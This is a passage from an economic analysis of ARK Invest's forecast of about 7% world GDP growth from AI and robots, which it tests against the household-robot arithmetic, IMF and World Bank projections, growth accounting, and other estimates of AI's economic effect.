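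The example is also American, while the forecast covers the world. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so even ARK's full 2.7 points would add only 0.6 or 0.7 points to world growth. In most other countries, the labour that the robot would replace is much cheaper. To estimate the worldwide market for household robots, ARK Invest assumed 2.8 billion workers who each do 2.3 hours of unpaid work a day, an average wage of $12 an hour and free time worth half of that. These assumptions value each worker's unpaid work at about $5,000 a year. At that value, a home with two such workers could not justify paying $20,000 a year for a robot, although it might at 1X's price.

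Where manufacturers build the robots also matters, because a country's GDP excludes imports. TK noted that nearly 90% of the humanoid robots sold in 2025 were Chinese. The price of a robot imported from China would mostly add to China's GDP, but ARK counts the whole $20,000 in its American figure. The world total is the same either way.

To place 72 million robots in five years, suppliers would have to deliver more than 14 million a year to American homes, nearly as many as the new cars Americans buy. Bank of America forecasts that 90,000 humanoids will be shipped worldwide in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030. If shipments grow at a steady rate between those years, they will total about 2.4 million over the five years, and many will go to factories and laboratories. Ecuyer (2025) wrote in *Ai* that household deployment could be 20 years away.

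According to TK, 1X sold its entire first-year production of 10,000 home robots in five days. But he described this year's deliveries as the first real test of a consumer humanoid in houses, and ARK projects that Tesla's Optimus robot could match human performance only by the end of the decade, if computing power and hardware keep improving. ARK Invest (2026) rated a humanoid's tasks as about 200,000 times as complex as a robotaxi's, though it called that multiple conceptual.

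ARK does not say when its five years would begin. Winton placed the investment in humanoids "into the 2030s", and on that schedule household robots can contribute very little to average growth between 2026 and 2030. Once 80% of households had a robot, output would stay higher, but growth would return to its earlier rate unless another technology sustained the faster pace. Winton presented the example as part of a change in the "equilibrium level of GDP growth", but a single wave of adoption, however large, does not change that level.

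### Benefits that GDP leaves out

ARK can reply that GDP misses much of the benefit of these technologies. Besides the $62,000, ARK lists further benefits of the robot that no official figure would include: consumer surplus, the value of extra leisure and better care of the home. ARK made the same point about AI software, blockchains and multiomics in its 2024 newsletter.

This criticism of GDP is sound, as one of Wood's medical examples shows. She valued a one-time cure for hereditary angioedema, a rare disease that causes attacks of swelling, at $11 million per patient because it would save the health system that much. She expected the manufacturer to charge about $3 million. Recorded spending on the patient's disease would then fall by $8 million, even though the patient was far better off. GDP would recover only as the money was spent on other things and the medical staff did other work.

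ARK's 7.3% forecast is for growth in real GDP as statisticians record it, so any benefit that ARK assigns to consumer surplus cannot count toward it. If households pay $6,000 for a robot that gives them $20,000 of value, for example, the other $14,000 is surplus and does not add to recorded GDP.

ARK could instead forecast a broader measure that includes the surplus, but it would then need a different baseline. The 3% average since 1900 and the IMF's 3.1% are both rates of GDP growth, and they leave out most of what people gained from antibiotics, refrigerators and free internet search. A fair comparison would include those benefits, which would make past growth higher too.

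GDP can also overstate growth in a way that favours ARK's forecast. When a paid robot takes over washing the dishes from a family member, GDP rises even though the dishes were already being washed. In the robot example, one household's recorded output rises about 24-fold, from $2,600 to $62,000 (Winton said "more than 30-fold"). But ARK estimates that the home was already receiving $68,000 worth of upkeep, so much of the recorded increase would come from work moving from the family to a paid robot.

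## How the forecast compares with economists' forecasts and recorded growth

World growth has hardly changed since ARK first forecast 7%. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook, October 2025* (2025) put it at 3.3% for 2024. Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) reports that the IMF put growth at 3.5% for 2025 and expected 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027. ARK originally forecast average growth of 7% over the seven years to 2030, and the first three are on course to average less than half of that.

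The conflict in the Middle East explains little of the shortfall. It has closed the Strait of Hormuz, which used to carry about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade. The IMF estimates that this has reduced world growth in 2026 by about 0.3 percentage points, so without it growth would have been about 3.4%.

### How the IMF and the World Bank make their forecasts

IMF staff forecast each economy separately, using shared assumptions, and combine the results. For the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), published in October, they assumed that governments would keep to their established policies, that exchange rates would stay at their August levels and that oil would average $95.74 a barrel in 2026. They also assumed that the boom in demand for AI would moderate, according to the Associated Press's *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). Forecasts made this way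 mostly extend present conditions and are poor at predicting a break in the trend, so the IMF's forecast of 3.1% growth is only weak evidence that no break is coming.

AI affects the IMF's figures mainly through investment. Axios' *AI is creating economic winners, says IMF* explains that spending on chips, servers and data centres raises demand now, while the productivity gains are still to come. The IMF underestimated this demand. In the first quarter of 2026, growth in South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Thailand, the leading exporters of AI hardware, beat its forecasts by an average of 4.4 percentage points. Growth in the rest of the world fell short by 0.3 points, so the boom barely shows in the world total.

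The World Bank's forecast for world growth is usually about half a percentage point lower than the IMF's, largely because the two bodies weight countries differently. The IMF uses purchasing power parity, which values output at common prices, so a haircut in Delhi counts for as much as the same haircut in New York. The Bank's headline figure uses market exchange rates, which make the output of poorer countries look smaller. India, which the IMF expects to grow 7%, is roughly 8% of the world economy at purchasing power parity and less than 4% at market exchange rates. The half-point difference is small next to the four points between ARK's forecast and the IMF's.

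### The productivity growth that 7% requires

The World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (June 2026) estimates that the world's potential growth, the fastest rate an economy can sustain without pushing up inflation, fell from 3.6% a year in the 2000s to 2.8% in the 2010s. The Bank projects 2.2% for the 2020s. Much of the decline comes from slower growth in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. That growth fell from 1.4% a year in the 2000s to 1.1% in the 2010s, and the Bank projects 0.8% for the 2020s.

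Growth accounting, the method Crafts used for steam, splits growth into three parts:

growth of output = growth of productivity + α × growth of capital + (1 − α) × growth of labour

Here α is capital's share of income, about one-third. Going from 2.2% to 7% takes another 4.8 percentage points. If the capital stock grows as fast as output, it supplies a third of that, or 1.6 points. Productivity has to supply the other 3.2, which means growth of 4% a year, five times the current rate. (Starting from the IMF's 3.1% instead, the answer is about 3.4%.)

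The Bank's most optimistic scenario assumes that AI lets the whole world match the strongest ten years of productivity growth on record in any economy, about 2.7% a year. That is 1.9 points more than in the baseline, and it would raise world economic growth from 2.2% to about 4% a year. The Bank calls such scenarios upper bounds because they assume that poor countries gain as much as rich ones.

ARK could answer that α will rise above one-third. If AI and robots can replace workers, as its newsletter argued, capital would account for more of production. If α rose to two-thirds, productivity growth of about 2.4% a year would be enough. That is still three times the current rate, and the world's stock of buildings, machines and software would also have to grow by 7% a year.

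### Estimates of what AI will add

The best-known low estimate, published in 2024 by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, covers the United States over ten years. He started with the share of tasks that AI could affect, about 20%, and assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within the decade, or 4.6% of all tasks. Multiplying that by his estimate of the average cost saving per task, 14.4%, gives a productivity gain of about 0.66% over the whole ten years. With some extra investment, GDP ends up 0.9–1.6% higher.

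Acemoglu based his estimate of cost savings on early experiments with chatbots and assumed that AI would save less on harder tasks. He also left out the possibility that AI speeds up science. His arithmetic is correct, but his estimate is for a scenario in which AI as it was in 2023 spreads slowly.

The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of its 2026 economic report, sets Acemoglu's estimate beside seven others that run as high as 45%. It argues that the lowest estimates already look wrong, because AI investment alone raised US GDP at an annualised rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025. This argument is weak because investment shows only how much firms are spending to adopt AI, while Acemoglu estimated how much more the economy would produce once they used it.

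Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with strong records and 401 members of the public about the United States economy. The median forecast was growth of 2.5% a year, above the roughly 2% in typical official and private forecasts but well below the 7% that ARK forecasts for the world. Economists gave a 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI can run a company as well as a capable chief executive and robots do nearly all household and factory work faster than people.

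The rapid scenario assumes technology at least as advanced as ARK's robot in every home, yet the median economist expected it to bring growth of only 3.5%. The economists were very unsure, with an 80% range for 2050 of 1% to 7%. ARK's figure is at the top of that range, which covers only one country and a date two decades later than ARK's.

Models that treat AI as a new kind of worker give much larger numbers. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, describe GATE, a model of the world economy from the research group Epoch AI. In the model, growth comes from AI workers, which chip factories can add far faster than the human population grows. Once AI can do 30% of all useful tasks, world growth may exceed 20% a year. When they added cautious investors, developers who capture only part of AI's value, and displaced workers who cannot change tasks, growth was still 12% a year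 when AI could do 40% of tasks.

In GATE's standard run, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. The run also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about fifty times as much as the largest announced project. They point out that GATE leaves out the time firms take to adopt a technology and the need for robots to do manual work. Those are two of the main obstacles to ARK's forecast, so GATE supports the forecast less than its growth rates suggest.

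In October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, cited a similarly high projection for the US economy at the IMF and World Bank meetings in Bangkok. It came from one of the company's internal models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Clark says AI’s impact accelerating quickly* (2026). The News International's *AI could boost US GDP to $44 trillion by 2030* (2026) gives the projected rise as $30 trillion to $44 trillion and quotes Clark calling it "very outlandish". That is an increase of 47%, or about 10% a year over four years.

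Clark's figure is close to the most extreme of three scenarios that Anthropic had published a month earlier. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the United States to 2030. AI takes over a growing share of cognitive work, which raises productivity, and the workers it displaces have to look for other jobs. In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15% a year, according to Fortune's *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026). Anthropic sells AI, so like ARK it has an interest in high growth figures, but it presents these as scenarios and includes a modest one.

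Even Clark's figure would not by itself raise world growth to 7%. The United States produces about a quarter of world output at market exchange rates, so raising its growth from 2.3% to 10% would add about two percentage points to world growth, for a total near 5%. The US share is about 15% under the IMF's weights, and the total would then be closer to 4%.

The table converts these estimates into extra growth per year. Except for the World Bank's, the conversions are approximate and not the sources' own.

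| Estimate | Region and period | Source of the growth | Extra growth, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | US, 10 years | Lower costs on about 5% of tasks | 0.1–0.2 |
| Survey median | US, 2030 | Respondents' judgement | 0.5 |
| Goldman Sachs, in the White House chapter | World, 10 years | Higher productivity | 0.7 |
| World Bank scenarios | World, 2026–39 | Assumed productivity gains | 0.6, 1.0 or 1.9 |
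| Bank for International Settlements paper, in the White House chapter | US, 10 years | Gains in every sector | 1.8–3.8 |
| Anthropic, extreme scenario | US, to 2030 | AI does nearly a third of all work | 6–7 |
| GATE with added obstacles | World, no fixed date | AI can do 40% of tasks | 9 |
| ARK | World, 2026–30 | Investment, robots and AI | 4 |

### Why the estimates differ so much

The forecasts differ mostly because people disagree about how many tasks AI will take over, and by when. In the modest Anthropic scenario reported in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), AI is used for 4% of tasks by 2030 and GDP is 1.6% larger than it would be without AI. GDP is 8.3% larger in the scenario with 12% of tasks, and 32% larger in the one with nearly a third. Acemoglu's estimate uses 4.6% of tasks, and the top of his range is almost the same as the result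 in the modest scenario.

Under ARK's forecast, the world economy would be about 22% larger in 2030 than it would be at the IMF's growth rate. A gain of that size falls between Anthropic's scenarios and corresponds to AI doing roughly a quarter of all work worldwide within about four years. In studies of the United States that the World Bank reviewed, AI is expected to make 5% to 15% of tasks more productive. ARK also counts on robots and robotaxis, which Anthropic's model of cognitive work leaves out, so some of that quarter could come from physical jobs, though these machines take the longest to build.

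The other big disagreement is about bottlenecks. With AI doing about 30% of tasks, Anthropic's model has GDP 32% larger in total, while GATE has it growing by more than 20% every year. Tasks depend on one another: a drug company that designs molecules a hundred times faster still has to wait for its clinical trials. A standard formula for this is

output = (average of xᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where xᵢ is the amount of each task done and a more negative ρ means that tasks replace one another less easily. GATE sets ρ at −0.65. Suppose AI supplies unlimited amounts of 30% of tasks and people do as much of the rest as before. Output then rises by at most 73%, because 0.7^(1/−0.65) is 1.73. With ρ at −2, the most it can rise is 20%. If displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, the limits are much higher, about 150% and 70%. (This is only one piece of GATE, in which AI workers keep multiplying and take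 over further tasks.)

Nobody knows the right value of ρ for an economy full of capable AI. Spending also tends to shift towards whatever AI can't do, because those services become relatively expensive, so slow-growing sectors make up a larger share of the total. Economists call this Baumol's growth disease. Potlogea and Ho found that it restrained growth less than they had expected, which counts against the most confident sceptics.

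### Wood's statement of August 2026

Reports in August 2026 put US growth in the second quarter at an annualised 1.5%, which is how much the economy would grow in a year at that quarter's pace. On August 29 Wood wrote on X that the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, had risen 25-fold in a year. She thought this was "likely to push real GDP growth per year toward double digit territory".

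Some headlines gave her forecast as "over 6%". Tiarsmith (2026), in *Elon Musk Says, "The AI Riptide Is Already Underway"*, quotes the post and traces the lower figure to a separate ARK forecast of 6–8% growth in US nominal GDP, which includes price rises. That forecast combines productivity growth of 5–7% with labour force growth of about 1%. These alone add up to 6–8%, so the forecast implies almost no inflation, although inflation was 3.7% in the second quarter.

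A 25-fold rise in tokens is weak evidence of GDP growth, because tokens have become much cheaper. ARK reports that the cost of producing them fell by more than 90% over a similar period. If prices fell by 90%, 25 times as many tokens would cost only 2.5 times as much, and if prices fell by 96%, total spending would not rise at all. Wood said that revenue at the leading AI companies had grown five- to tenfold, which is extraordinary for any business, but it started from a small base relative to a $30 trillion economy.

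The stronger version of her argument is that cheap tokens make their users more productive. The economist Xi Chunying, writing for the Chinese business site Huxiu in September, doubted that this could happen fast enough. He noted that US productivity growth has usually been 1–2% a year and reached only about 3% during the internet boom. He expected US growth of 1.5–3% over the next year or two, and possibly 4–5% in three to five years if companies rebuild their operations around AI. He considered double-digit growth extremely unlikely.

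The Deep Dive dismissed Wood's 2022 forecast of 30–50% growth, but that forecast depended on AGI, which she did not expect before 2028, so it has not failed yet. Growth has so far been nearly four percentage points a year below the January 2024 forecast of 7%.

### Fast progress, slow spread

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, said in September 2026 that the range of tasks AI models can complete on their own doubles about every four to seven months. Yet the World Bank reported in June that less than a fifth of US firms were using AI. In low-income countries, only one in four people used the internet in 2022.

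A long delay before productivity gains appear would be normal. In a discussion that Zhao Ying reported for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, McCrory said that large firms must first reorganise their data and give the models the right background information. Winton's 2019 chart shows this early drag on productivity. McCrory estimated that today's models, used as they are now, could raise US labour productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points a year if the gains spread through the economy over a decade. That would be a historic improvement, and better models should add to it.

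The gap may also mean that AI's effect on growth is smaller than its abilities suggest. The Harvard economist Jason Furman, speaking with McCrory, said that the parts of the economy AI cannot automate may hold back overall growth. Earlier technologies also suggest a smaller effect. The World Bank cites estimates that electricity added about 0.9 percentage points a year to productivity growth in Europe once it had spread widely, and that information technology added about 0.5 points.

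If AI's effect on productivity is delayed, productivity should rise first in the firms and industries that adopted AI earliest, and then in the national figures. If the effect is small, adoption will keep rising without a rise in productivity. Delay seems the better explanation at present, because the most capable models are new and few firms use them.

But a delay does not justify a forecast for 2030. On Winton's curve, the drag on growth lasts seven years, so it would end in late 2029 if the count starts with ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Winton gave most of his technologies earlier dates, and by his curve those technologies should all have been raising growth since 2022 at the latest.

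### The growth needed from 2027

Each year of growth below ARK's forecast average raises the rate required in the remaining years. Average growth of 7% a year for 2024–30 would make the economy 1.61 times as large (1.07^7). Growth of 3.3%, 3.5% and 3.1% in the first three years makes it 1.10 times as large. It must then grow by a factor of 1.46 over the last four years, which requires 9.9% a year. The table repeats this calculation for ARK's later versions, using the IMF's figure of 3.1% for 2026.

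| ARK's target | Growth needed each year, 2027–30 | Growth needed each year, 2028–30, if 2027 brings the IMF's 3.4% |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 7% for 2024–30 | 9.9% | 12.1% |
| GDP of $190 trillion in 2030 | 8.8% | 10.7% |
| Average of 7.3% for 2026–30 | 8.4% | 10.1% |

According to ARK, the world economy has grown by less than 7% in every year since 1950. Several East Asian economies grew by around 10% in their best years, but they were adopting machines and methods that richer countries had already developed.

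Wood's version, in which growth only has to reach 7% by 2030, is still mathematically possible. Growth would have to rise by about one percentage point every year from 3.1% in 2026, reaching roughly 4.1% in 2027. The IMF's forecast for 2027 is 0.7 points lower.
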